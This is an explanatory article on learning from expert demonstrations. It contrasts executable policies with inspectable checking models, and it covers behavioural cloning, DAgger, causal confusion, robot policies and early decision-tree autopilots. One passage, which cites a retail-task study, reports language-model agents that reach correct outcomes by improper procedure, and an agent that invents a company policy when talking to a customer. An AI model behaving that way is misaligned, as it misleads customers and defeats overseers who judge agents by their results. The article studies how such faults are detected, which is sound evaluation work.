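# Learning executable policies versus inspectable models from expert demonstrations

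## What is the difference between a model that performs a task and one that describes it?

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from recordings of an expert at work. Engineers use it to train robots and vehicles, and language model developers use a form of it when they train a model on answers written by people. The result is usually a program that can do the task. But the same recordings can also yield a description of how the expert works that is short enough for a person to read. This description is useful for checking whether a software agent (a program that observes its surroundings and acts on its own) goes about the task properly.

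Wallace (2009) argued in *Behavior Bounding* that a model complete enough to perform a task is usually too complex to help anyone check an agent. The argument grew out of work on simulated military pilots. People who test agents built on language models have since had much the same difficulty.

### What a demonstration records

A demonstration is a recording of an expert performing a task. A learning program needs it in steps. At each step there is a state *s*, meaning the condition of the environment at that moment, and an action *a*, meaning what the actor does. Wallace adds the set of goals *G* that the actor is pursuing, and defines a behaviour trace as the time-ordered sequence

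B = ((s, G, a)₀, (s, G, a)₁, …, (s, G, a)ₙ)

For example, a pilot must contact the control tower before landing. At one step, the state includes the aircraft's height, its distance from the runway and the radio frequency. The goals are to return to base and, as part of that, to contact the tower, and the action is to send a message. Some steps later, the goal is to land and the action is to lower the wheels.

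An observer can record states and actions, but not goals. A software agent can write its goals to a file as it runs, while a human expert has to say them aloud or annotate the recording immediately afterwards. Goals matter because two pilots may change frequency for different reasons, one to call the tower and the other to call a wingman, and a record of actions alone would not distinguish them. Even with goals, a trace leaves out most of the actor's thinking. If a pilot weighed two approaches before choosing one, only the choice appears. Leaving out this reasoning allows both people and programs to supply traces in the same format. Many collections of demonstrations also omit goals and keep only state-action pairs.

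A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does next. The standard notation is π(a|s), the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The simplest way to learn a policy from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict the expert's action from the state. A rollout is one run of a policy in its environment or a simulator, and it produces a new trace.

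### One habit, captured twice

Suppose a program learns a full control policy from a hundred recorded flights. The policy gives a probability for every control movement in every situation. Even a crude table covering six instruments with ten possible readings each would have a million rows, and a neural network replaces the rows with a long list of numbers. The habit of calling the tower is in there somewhere, but no single row states it. It exists only as a pattern: the probability of landing stays near zero in all the states where the call has not yet happened. (This also requires the state to include a record of the call. A policy that receives only the current instrument readings cannot tell whether the pilot has already spoken to the tower.)

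The other way to capture the habit is with an ordering rule that Contact-Tower comes before Land. If Land occurs at step *j* of a trace, then Contact-Tower occurs at some step *i* < *j*. The rule is easy to understand, and a simple program can test any number of traces against it. But it cannot be used to fly an aircraft, because it contains nothing about speed, height or heading. A pilot who called the tower and then crashed short of the runway would not have broken the rule, since no landing took place.

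The policy is an executable model, a learned model complete enough to perform the task. The ordering rule is an inspectable model, one short and plain enough for a person to read and check, whether or not it can perform the task. Many models fall between the two. For example, a decision tree of thirty yes-or-no tests could replace the million rows and land the aircraft in calm weather but perform poorly in wind. The tree would be a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates another so that people can study it. Its fidelity is how closely its actions match the original's.

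The definitions allow a model to be both executable and inspectable, and on an easy task it can be both. Murphy and Pazzani described CLIPS-R, an early system for checking software agents, in 1994. It was tested on two agents, one with nine rules and one with fifteen, few enough to read in one sitting. Wallace's argument concerns tasks that need far more rules.

### Validation when the expert is the only specification

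A specification defines correct behaviour. In *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, Pezzè and Young (2008) define verification as checking that an implementation is consistent with a specification, and validation as assessing whether a system meets its users' real needs. Lecture slides from UC Irvine phrase verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" Confirming over a thousand runs that the pilot agent always calls before landing is verification. Deciding whether it should still hold off landing when the radio has failed is validation, and no number of runs will settle that. Specifications contain mistakes because people write them, and Pezzè and Young hold that validation "necessarily involves human judgment".

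Wallace's agents are a hard case because nobody has a specification to begin with. The main example, TacAir-Soar, flew virtual aircraft in training exercises in place of unavailable human pilots. Trainees learn the right lessons only if the agent flies as an expert would, so shooting down the enemy is not enough. No document fully describes how an expert flies. Experts can fly far better than they can explain flying, and the engineers who turn their explanations into code do not know the job. Wallace trusts interviews with experts on the broad structure of a task but not on the details, so the standard is the expert's actual behaviour.

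This is why model checking, in which software proves that a program obeys a set of logical constraints, does not solve the problem. It relies on the constraints being correct, and here they are as doubtful as the program.

Behaviour is also a difficult standard to apply, because an expert performs the same task differently on different days. A departure from the recordings may be a fault or another good way of doing the task. Traditionally, the developer and the expert address this by watching the agent together through many scenarios. By then the major faults are gone, and they find nothing wrong in most of what they watch.

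Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, describe the same problem with agents built on language models. Their basic evidence is the trajectory, a record of the agent's reasoning steps, tool use and observations, which is similar to a behaviour trace. Many failures are visible only in the trajectory. A good test oracle, a means of deciding whether observed behaviour is correct, is hard to build for these agents because the same request can produce many different and equally acceptable runs.

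*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) supports the point that a correct final state is weak evidence of sound procedure. On a set of retail tasks, GPT-5's success rate was 0.79 by outcome alone and 0.58 when success also required sound procedure. A Mistral model's rate fell from 0.68 to 0.16 and Kimi-K2's from 0.61 to 0.27, so the Mistral model ranked above Kimi-K2 by outcome but below it when procedure counted. These models are no longer current, but the reversal means that someone choosing between two agents by results alone could pick the one that more often reached the right result improperly.

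### Wallace's argument

Comparing raw recordings one by one becomes impractical as tasks grow, so Wallace proposes building models of the expert and the agent from their traces and comparing the models instead. Each model has to meet five requirements.

| Requirement | What it asks of the model | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low complexity | Be much simpler than the agent's own program | Otherwise the model is as hard to build as the agent, and no easier to read |
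| Low human effort | Come from recordings with little or no supervision | Otherwise the work of building the model replaces the work of watching the agent |
| Compatibility | Fit both human and software actors | The comparison needs both, so the model can hold only what both can supply |
| Efficiency | Stay affordable to compute as the task grows | A model that grows with every behaviour it covers soon becomes unusable |
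| Efficacy | Bring out the similarities and differences between two actors | This is what the comparison is for |

Efficacy conflicts with the other criteria. The ordering rule catches an agent that lands unannounced but misses one that calls on the wrong frequency. A developer can add the frequency, then the distance at which the call should happen, then the exceptions for emergencies. Each addition catches more errors but makes the model longer. Taken to its limit, this process produces an executable model, which has the greatest efficacy but which Wallace expects to be harder for a person to use than the agent's hand-written rules. The paper includes no measurement of this difficulty.

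Using a model to check an agent can lead to the recursive validation problem. The checking model comes from a limited set of recordings and may itself be wrong, so someone has to check it before relying on it. If it is as complex as the agent, this is as much work as checking the agent directly, and a second checking model of the same size would have the same problem.

In CLIPS-R, for example, the user supplies constraints on how a task may end (the car must not be out of fuel) and on the order of actions (unlock the door before opening it). Very detailed constraints resemble the agent's own rules and are about as hard to write and check, while loose ones may miss errors in a complex task. Wallace also asks why a developer who could list every constraint on correct behaviour did not build them into the agent.

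According to *Behavior Bounding*, a simple checking model cannot serve as the agent's program, however well it describes the expert, because it cannot generate behaviour. An agent may need to search ahead or weigh up options, and the model leaves out those calculations, yet it can still expose a large class of errors. Wallace's method, behavior bounding, assumes that this makes an incomplete model useful, and *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) makes a similar assumption about models learned from a handful of runs. Pezzè and Young call a check optimistic if it may accept a program that lacks the property in question. An incomplete model is optimistic about everything it omits, so an agent that passes the tower rule may still be unable to land.

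Wallace rejects using a learned policy as the standard for validation, even if a program can learn the whole task from the expert. In military and other mission-critical work, a person still has to sign off on the agent, and learned knowledge makes that harder because it has no author to document it or answer questions about a particular part. The validator also wants to know whether the policy has picked up the expert's way of working, and using the policy as the standard assumes that it has.

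### Is a simpler model always easier to check?

Among small models, lower complexity often does not mean greater readability, although the requirement of low complexity assumes that it does. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) compares two decision trees for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. One tree tests only for odour, and a reader learns almost nothing from it about the larger model it represents. The other makes about six tests on average and shows which combinations of features lead to each classification.

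Programmers have tried for decades to measure how hard code is to understand. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) describes an experiment in which none of 121 candidate measures captured this difficulty accurately. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2025) also reports that many standard complexity metrics correlate poorly with human comprehension.

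Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, showed 390 people pairs of rules, one short and one long, and asked which seemed more plausible. They chose subject areas in which participants could not reliably judge the truth. The nearly 3,000 judgments showed no general preference for the short rules, and in two of the four areas people leaned towards the long ones. However, a long rule may seem plausible without being easy to use. The researchers treat comprehensibility separately, defining one model as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases.

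Simulatability is the ease with which a person can work out by hand what a model will do, and small models are easier to simulate. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found, in experiments with 3,800 participants, that people could better predict the output of a transparent model with few inputs. But transparency made people worse at noticing the model's sizable mistakes, apparently because it gave them too much to take in. This matters for validators, whose job is to notice mistakes.

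So "low complexity" is best read as a stand-in for the reader's effort and error rate, which are harder to measure. The recursive problem remains, since it requires only that the checking model be much easier to check than the agent, and one ordering rule is clearly easier to check than a million-row table. But cutting a model from forty rules to twenty may not make it easier to check, and only a test with readers can show whether it does.

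### Does the reader have to be human?

Wallace assumes that a person will read the checking model. A language model could in principle read one of any length, where a person would tire, so simplicity would matter much less. The evidence so far is discouraging. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), language models judging other models' outputs tended to approve them. The judge that caught the most wrong outputs caught 53.5% of them, and it also accepted the fewest correct ones. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of judges for agent trajectories in which no judge did well on every type of task.

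Better models may raise those scores, but they may not remove a problem described in *Not Self-Decidable* (2026). Language models overstate what an automatic verifier can check, and they tend to make the same errors, so a second model's opinion helps little. A newer reasoning model widened the disagreement. Part of that evaluation rests on only 36 artificial records, and the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

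Using an AI judge also brings back the problem of checking the checker. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that an incorrect oracle can reject valid behaviour or overlook a defect, so checking the oracle is part of the testing problem. A large language model used as the judge is much more complex than the ordering rule it would replace.

Dividing the work between a person and a program is more promising. Pezzè and Young give the example of a rule that every significant term in a document must appear in its glossary. Software cannot reliably decide which terms are significant, and people are bad at tedious look-up, so a person marks the terms and a program checks the glossary. An inspectable model allows the same division. An expert reads the tower rule once, decides whether it is right and adds the exception for a failed radio. A program then applies the rule to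 every trace.

This works only for faults that someone can state as a rule. In *Beyond Task Completion*, a program could confirm that an agent had taken an unnecessary action by comparing its actions with a list of the expected ones. There was no such test for an agent that invented a company policy, because that fault lies in what the agent told the customer. The evaluation used a language model to judge faults of that kind, and people who checked a sample of 150 of its assessments by hand agreed with 89.3% of them.

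## How are executable policies learned from demonstrations, and how do they fail?

Developers who need an agent that can fly, not just a rule for checking how an agent flies, usually start with behavioural cloning. This method trains the agent to predict the expert's actions from recordings, without needing a description of the task.

### The behavioural cloning loss

Suppose the recordings contain N pairs, each made up of a state sᵢ and the action aᵢ that the expert took there. A neural network with adjustable numbers θ assigns a probability π_θ(a|s) to every possible action. Training searches for the θ that minimises

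L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ|sᵢ)

This quantity is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the expert's action, averaged over all the pairs. If the expert lowered the wheels and the network gave that action a probability of 0.9, the pair's value is about 0.11. With a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6. Training changes θ in small steps that lower the average, so the recorded actions become more probable. For continuous actions, such as the position of a control stick, developers often use the squared distance between the predicted and recorded positions instead.

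The formula does not include the outcome of the flight. This is partly a strength, because some skills are easy to demonstrate and hard to specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grip a wet cup. Supervised fine-tuning of language models is also behavioural cloning, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word).

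### How small errors compound

The loss is an average over states the expert visited. Once the policy is in control, its own actions determine which states come next, and these can differ from the recorded ones, which is called distribution shift. A policy that drifts left of the runway, where the expert never went, receives a view that no recording contains, so its next action is more likely to be wrong as well.

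*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and let ε be the policy's average chance per step of choosing a different action from the expert, measured in the expert's own states. Until its first mistake, the policy acts exactly as the expert would, so it stays in states the expert visits and ε applies. After that there is no guarantee. In the worst case, that step and every later one have a loss of 1, so a first mistake at step t leads to a loss of T − t + 1 from that step onward.

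If the chance of a mistake is ε at every step, the expected extra cost is at most

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of T. But ε is only an average, and the mistakes might all come at the start. The policy would then go wrong at the first step with probability εT and lose all T steps, for an expected cost of εT². The general bound is therefore J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT², where J is the expected total cost and π* is the expert's policy.

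With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected loss would be 0.1 per run if each mistake affected only the step on which it happened. If mistakes compound, the expected loss can reach about 5 when they are evenly spread and 10 when they come at the start. Doubling the task to 200 steps doubles the loss without compounding to 0.2, but quadruples the loss from early mistakes to 40. These are worst-case bounds. A cloned policy does this badly on some tasks, but a policy that recovers from its mistakes, such as by steering back after drifting left, loses much less.

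### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, in which the expert labels the states that the learner reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action was right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
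5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that performs best in validation runs.

The expert can also take some of the actions during early rounds, because a poor first policy may spend its time in states that a better one would never reach.

To see why this helps, suppose the learner flies the first few steps and the expert flies the rest. Having the learner fly one more step matters only if the two disagree on that step. If one wrong action adds at most *u* to the cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the extra cost over all T steps is at most *u*Tε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the learner itself visits. The full bound is J(π) ≤ J(π*) + *u*Tε + O(1), where the last term does not grow with T.

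With ε = 0.001, T = 100 and *u* = 1, the middle term is 0.1. If one wrong action can ruin the whole task, *u* may be as large as T, and the term is back to 10. Calling the tower on the wrong frequency has a small *u* because the expert can retune and call again, but stalling just above the ground has a large *u* because even the expert cannot recover. The proof also assumes that some available policy can imitate the expert well across all the collected states, that the expert can be consulted for roughly *u*T rounds, and that the loss is strongly convex, which is generally not true for deep networks.

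The experiments used two video games. In a kart-racing game, a policy copied a human's steering, and extra laps of expert driving did not make it fall off the track less often. The laps were all similar and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding about one lap of data, the policy never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., cloned policies often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so the recordings did not show how to get free of one.

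DAgger remains a standard remedy in robotics, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026). Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied it to agents that fix software bugs, with a larger language model as the expert. Learners with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than the same learners solved with the best rival training method. A language model can keep supplying the expert judgments DAgger needs, whereas a human pilot has to judge thousands of situations without being in control of the aircraft.

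### When the quadratic bound does not apply

The εT² bound made cloning look unsuitable for long tasks, yet developers kept using it successfully. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) offers an explanation. The bound comes from multiplying the highest possible error rate by the largest possible loss from an error, but for a deterministic expert the two cannot occur together. With a given number of recordings, the error rate per step is highest when the mistakes are concentrated in a few runs, and each of those runs can fail only once, however many mistakes it contains.

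Counting whole runs instead of steps gives an extra loss of order R·log|Π|/n, where n is the number of recorded runs, |Π| is the number of policies available to the learner, and R is the most that a run can lose. Task length no longer appears explicitly. If every step can lose 1, however, R equals the number of steps, T, and the extra loss grows linearly with T, as it does with DAgger. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with the total reward kept on the same scale, longer tasks did not widen the gap between the cloned policy and the expert.

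The result requires the logarithmic loss, a policy that uses the same parameters at every step, and an expert whose policy is among the candidates. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) describes work in which errors compound again when the expert's policy is not among the candidates. This can easily happen, for example when a human pilot feels the aircraft move but the policy receives only camera images.

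Experts also make mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a learner that must match a good expert but sees only a noisy version, in which each action has a probability η of being noise. If the learner has only recordings, the number of T-step runs it needs grows like (1 − η)^−T, which is a factor of about 170 for η = 0.05 and T = 100. If it can query the noisy expert in the states it reaches itself, the number grows only polynomially with T.

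Continuous actions cause a different problem because a policy can never match them exactly. It can choose the same radio frequency as the expert, but its stick position will always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error can then grow exponentially with T, even if the physical system damps out disturbances on its own. The result applies to any method that learns only from recordings and produces a simple policy, roughly one that maps the current state smoothly to a single action. More complicated policies can avoid the problem, as can recordings that cover a wide enough spread of states. In an unstable system, no method that learns only from the expert's ordinary recordings avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

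Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two simple measures prevent a policy's errors from compounding exponentially. If the system is stable on its own, the policy can output short sequences of actions. Otherwise, the developer can add small random disturbances to the expert's actions during recording, so that the data include recoveries. Neither measure requires asking the expert repeatedly for input.

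So εT² is neither the usual error nor an upper limit on it. Policies with the same low error on recorded demonstrations can have errors that stay constant in one task and grow exponentially in another, and the loss on those recordings does not distinguish the two cases.

### Causal confusion

Causal confusion is one reason a policy makes mistakes, which can then spread by compounding. It occurs when the policy predicts the expert's action from something that merely accompanies the action, often a by-product, rather than from what prompted it.

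In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a car whose dashboard lamp comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, a lit lamp predicts braking very well, so a policy that sees the dashboard can reach a low loss by braking whenever the lamp is on. On the road, the lamp stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy does not brake for a pedestrian. A policy that cannot see the dashboard has to rely on the road, and drives better.

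The experiments used five simulated tasks: a car climbing a hill, a hopping robot and three Atari games. For each task, two policies with the same network design were trained on the same demonstrations, but one also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the screen. Both reached near-zero error on recordings held back from training. When the policies controlled the tasks themselves, the one with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, it had the lower error on the held-back recordings but still scored worse.

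De Haan and colleagues cite a driving-simulator experiment by Wang and colleagues as showing the same pattern. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's driving better than one that did not, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. The collision counts varied widely.

Their remedy was to train one network that could act with any subset of its inputs switched off, run it with different subsets, and keep the inputs that were associated with high rewards. On the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, tens of runs were enough to find the true causes. DAgger also helped, but it needed hundreds of expert answers for hill-climbing and tens of thousands for hopping. The remedy works best when the inputs separate into distinct factors, which camera images do not do by themselves.

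Researchers have since found many variants. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with policies that learn to repeat their previous action. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a cup always stands next to a bowl during training, so a robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the human looked to reduce such errors. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still treats the problem as unsolved, because each variant has needed its own fix and querying the expert is expensive.

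### How current robot policies work

Most robot policies still come from behavioural cloning, but they rarely choose one action at a time. An action-chunking policy predicts the next *k* actions from one observation and carries out some or all of them before using a new observation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of chunking on Libero and Robomimic, two sets of simulated handling tasks with human demonstrations. It also tests a delayed policy, which chooses one action at each step from an observation made several steps earlier.

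| Success rate (%) | Single actions | Chunks | Delayed single actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 |

Surprisingly, older information helps. One reason is that people pause. When opening a drawer, the demonstrators stopped at the handle for several steps before pulling. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so a policy can't infer from the current image alone how long the pause has lasted. An image from before the pause is a better guide. An older observation also predates the policy's latest errors, so it looks more like the training data. On Robomimic, where chunks kept an advantage, Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an averaging effect, in which the network learns to predict each action from observations at many delays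 and behaves like several policies combined.

Diffusion policies address a different weakness. If half the experts pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy trained on squared distance learns the average, which leads into the obstacle. A diffusion policy generates actions the way image generators produce pictures. During training, random noise is added to a recorded action or chunk, and the network learns to remove it, given the current observation. In use, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it over several passes, so different starting noise can lead to the left route or the right one. It is unclear how often this matters. Lazzati and colleagues found that their diffusion policies seldom showed more than one strategy. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that such policies help even when the expert has only one strategy, because they can avoid the exponential growth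 in error that affects simple policies.

A vision-language-action model starts from a network already trained on images and text, and is then trained on robot demonstrations paired with written instructions. One example is π0.5, built by the robotics company Physical Intelligence (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025). Given camera images and an instruction such as "clean the kitchen", it first outputs a subtask, such as "pick up the plate". It then uses the images and the subtask to generate a chunk of movements for the arms, grippers and base through flow matching, a method related to diffusion. During training, the network receives mixtures τ*a* + (1 − τ)ω of a recorded chunk *a* and random noise ω, with τ between 0 and 1, and learns to predict the difference between the noise and the actions. When the robot runs, the network turns noise into actions in 10 steps.

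π0.5's training data included about 400 hours from mobile robots working in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first training phase came from other sources, such as other robots and the web. In three real homes outside the training data, π0.5 consistently managed jobs such as putting dishes in the sink. The score for each job was roughly the share completed, averaged over ten trials.

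Its successor, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), also learns from failures. Its training recordings have labels for speed, quality (from 1 to 5) and any mistakes, so an operator can request fast, high-quality work without mistakes. The model folded a T-shirt on a type of robot for which it had no laundry data, and matched expert human operators who were controlling that robot for the first time. It has about five billion parameters, far too many for a validator to read.

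π0.5 generates readable subtasks that resemble the goals in Wallace's traces, but these subtasks may not drive the robot's movements. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* cites evidence that vision-language-action models respond little to changes in their instructions. A validator could test whether this is true of π0.5 by changing the subtask while keeping the images the same.

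### What a good score leaves unknown

Low imitation error means that a policy predicts the expert's actions well in states the expert visited, and a high success rate means that it usually finishes the task under the test conditions. Neither measure shows which cues the policy uses. Test runs quickly reveal the flaw in the brake-lamp policy, because the lamp stops being useful once the policy is driving. They may never reveal the flaw in the robot that looks for the bowl, because its success rate stays high if the test kitchen also keeps the bowl beside the cup.

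A policy can also fail in states that are missing from the demonstrations. If no recorded flight had a failed radio, the training loss does not constrain what the policy does when the radio fails, and a success rate from flights with working radios does not show it. The policy might circle, or land unannounced. DAgger adds only the states that the learner reaches during training.

A good score also does not show that the policy has learned the expert's reasons. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, describes fine-tuning as copying the expert's path without learning why it was good. Inferring the expert's goals, as inverse reinforcement learning does, is a different task. In the drawer example, Lazzati and colleagues suggest that people may pause to make sure they have a firm grip. A chunking policy can reproduce the pause perfectly, but if it chose the whole chunk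 before the pause began, it does not use the pause to check the grip. If the handle slips, a person would grip it again, but the policy would still pull.

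## What happened when demonstrations were turned into readable trees and rules?

Some of the first policies cloned from human pilots were decision trees. A decision tree chooses an action through a branching series of tests on the current state, such as whether the airspeed is above 100 knots. A person can trace any of its decisions by hand. A tree that could fly an aircraft would therefore be both an executable policy and an inspectable model.

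In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) turned demonstrations in a flight simulator into decision trees. The trees could fly the simulated aircraft, but they were harder to read and less robust than the researchers had hoped. Much of the later work tried to fix both problems at once.

### Learning to Fly

Three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times in a simulator. They took off and climbed to 2,000 feet, levelled out, turned right, turned left back towards the runway, lined up with it, descended and landed. The simulator logged up to 1,000 control actions per flight, about 90,000 in all, along with readings such as airspeed, altitude, compass heading and the angles of the nose and wings.

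The recordings needed a lot of preparation, which Bain and Sammut (2001) describe in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*. People take at least a second to respond to a sudden event, so the researchers paired each action with slightly earlier readings. They also kept the three pilots' data separate, because one pilot might hold a steady altitude with the throttle and another by tipping the nose up and down, and a mixture of the two styles would match neither. Finally, they divided each flight into its seven stages, because the same readings call for different actions in a climb and a descent. Earlier attempts to learn from whole flights had failed, according to *Learning by Observation in a Complex Domain* (van Lent and Laird, 1998).

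For each stage, a program called C4.5 built four trees, one each for the elevator (which tips the nose), the rollers (which bank the wings), the thrust and the flaps. This gave 28 trees per pilot. To build a tree, C4.5 looks for the test that best separates the recorded actions, uses it to divide the data, and repeats this on each part. Another program translated the trees into if-statements in the language C, and hand-written code determined which stage the flight had reached.

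The autopilot took off, followed the flight plan and landed. It flew more smoothly than the pilot it copied, which the researchers called a clean-up effect. Pilots make small slips and then correct them, but most of these slips and corrections were missing from the trees.

### Pruning until the autopilot failed

Pruning, which removes branches near the ends of a tree, eliminated the slips. In noisy data, many of those branches fit only the noise. A common rule is to cut a branch if the tree predicts the data just as well without it. Sammut and colleagues went further by testing each pruned tree in the flight simulator. They pruned lightly at first, then harder each time, until the tree could no longer control the aircraft properly. Bain and Sammut take the smallest tree that still worked to be the most readable.

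This procedure scores a tree by how well it flies rather than by its imitation error on the recordings. But the tree's length depends on the task, so a reader would have a thousand branches to read if landing required that many.

Some of the results were very short, such as one pilot's elevator tree for take-off, which had only two tests. The autopilot kept the stick level if the nose was more than 4 degrees above the horizon, and pulled back hard if the nose was lower and the aircraft was moving. The nose usually ended up at about 11 degrees, close to what the pilot achieved, because the autopilot reproduced the human delay between seeing and acting. That delay was in the surrounding code, so even with a tree this short, a reader couldn't have worked out the final angle from the tree alone.

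The trees for the big left turn were much more complex. To make them understandable, the researchers pruned them further than they otherwise would have:

| Control | Condition | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rollers | Heading above 114 | Roll gently right |
| Rollers | Heading 114 or below, bank 8 or less | Roll firmly left |
| Rollers | Heading 114 or below, bank over 8 | Stop rolling |
| Elevator | Bank 2 or less | Keep the nose level |
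| Elevator | Bank between 2 and 10 | Pull back slightly |
| Elevator | Bank over 10 | Pull back a little more |

A steep turn needs both controls, because the pilot has to pull back on the stick as the wings bank. The roller tree banks the aircraft and the elevator tree responds to the bank, which produces a coordinated turn, but neither tree refers to the other. Someone who checked the trees one at a time could approve both without noticing that they work together, or could change the bank limit in one and spoil the other.

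The table is also limited as evidence about the autopilot because it shows a simplified copy of the trees used to fly the turn. This copy is a surrogate model, and Bain and Sammut do not report its fidelity.

A readable tree could also reveal the kind of mistake that the brake-lamp policy made. Suppose a thrust tree set full thrust only once the airspeed was high. Full thrust and high airspeed would occur together in recordings, but thrust produces speed, so an autopilot following this rule might never take off. Someone who knows how aircraft work could spot the mistake by reading the tree, without a test flight, but might miss a rule that reversed a less familiar relationship.

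### Why the clones were brittle

Bain and Sammut later judged the early clones to be brittle and hard to understand. The trees were often very large. A clone could fail if the starting conditions changed or the flight was disturbed, and it could fail entirely in situations outside its training data. Donald Michie, one of the original researchers, later described the behaviour of even successful clones as "mindless".

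They trace the brittleness to the form of the rules. Each tree maps readings directly to control settings and contains nothing about the pilot's goal. A pilot who wants to reach 2,000 feet can get there from an unexpected position, but a tree that only reproduces the pilot's stick movements cannot work out new ones. Van Lent and Laird add that the trees stopped being useful once the flight plan or the type of aircraft changed. The trees also did not predict the effects of an action, so a planning program could not use them to compare courses of action.

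The missing goals also make the rules harder for a reader to check. "Pull back when the bank exceeds 2" is easy to follow, but to judge whether it is right, a validator has to guess that it belongs to a turn.

### Learning the goals separately

One remedy was to ask the expert for more information. David Stirling's CHURPS method, from 1995, begins with a table in which the expert scores from 0 to 1 how strongly each control affects each quantity. A program uses the table to generate plans for every combination of small and large errors, including cases where some controls have failed. C4.5 then compresses the plans into trees. In one example, control A affects a quantity most, followed by D and F. The tree switches to D if A fails, and to F if D has failed too. An ordinary controller then calculates how far to move the chosen control.

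CHURPS also needed exact goals. The pilots in *Learning to Fly* only had to turn left until their heading was between 140 and 180 degrees. For CHURPS, the same turn required a roll of 25 ± 2, a pitch of 3 ± 5, an airspeed of 100 ± 40 knots and limits on the climb rate. Specifying all this was more work for the expert, but the controllers were smoother and more robust than the clones. The tolerances also help a validator, because a program can test a recorded flight against them directly.

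Bain and Sammut tried to learn both parts from recordings. Their method, GRAIL, learns one set of rules for the pilot's goals and another for the effects of the controls. For take-off, the goal rules set a target angle for the nose based on height and distance. The target is steep for most of the climb and becomes shallower in two steps as the aircraft nears 2,000 feet. GRAIL subtracts the current angle from the target to find how fast the nose should move, then looks for the effects rule that comes closest to producing that rate. If the nose should rise at a rate of 3, for example, the matching rule sets the elevator to −0.28.

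The rules were far shorter than the trees of the best earlier clone:

| | Lines of C, original method | Lines of C, GRAIL | Flights used, original method | Flights used, GRAIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take-off | 221 | 65 | 30 | 1 |
| Landing | 8,542 | 680 | 30 | 5 |

The original landing trees came from 8,428 recorded examples and, once translated into C, had slightly more lines than that. The translation less than doubled the line count, so even without it the trees were far too long to summarize how someone lands. GRAIL's version was shorter, but at 680 lines it was still too long to read quickly. It also flew less well, with a reasonable approach to the runway but a landing that had not matched the earlier clone's. Bain and Sammut suspected that GRAIL would cope better with new starting conditions, but they had not yet shown it.

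Isaac and Sammut (2003), in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, took the same idea further. They learned the goal settings separately from the control skill, and used model trees for both. Each branch of a model tree ends in a small formula instead of a fixed action, so the tree can have far fewer branches. They also allowed for the pilots' reaction times and habit of anticipating the next goal. The resulting clones flew manoeuvres in turbulence on a realistic simulator, and reused what they had learned on a flight path that included new manoeuvres. Isaac and Sammut conclude that the clones were robust, reusable and readable.

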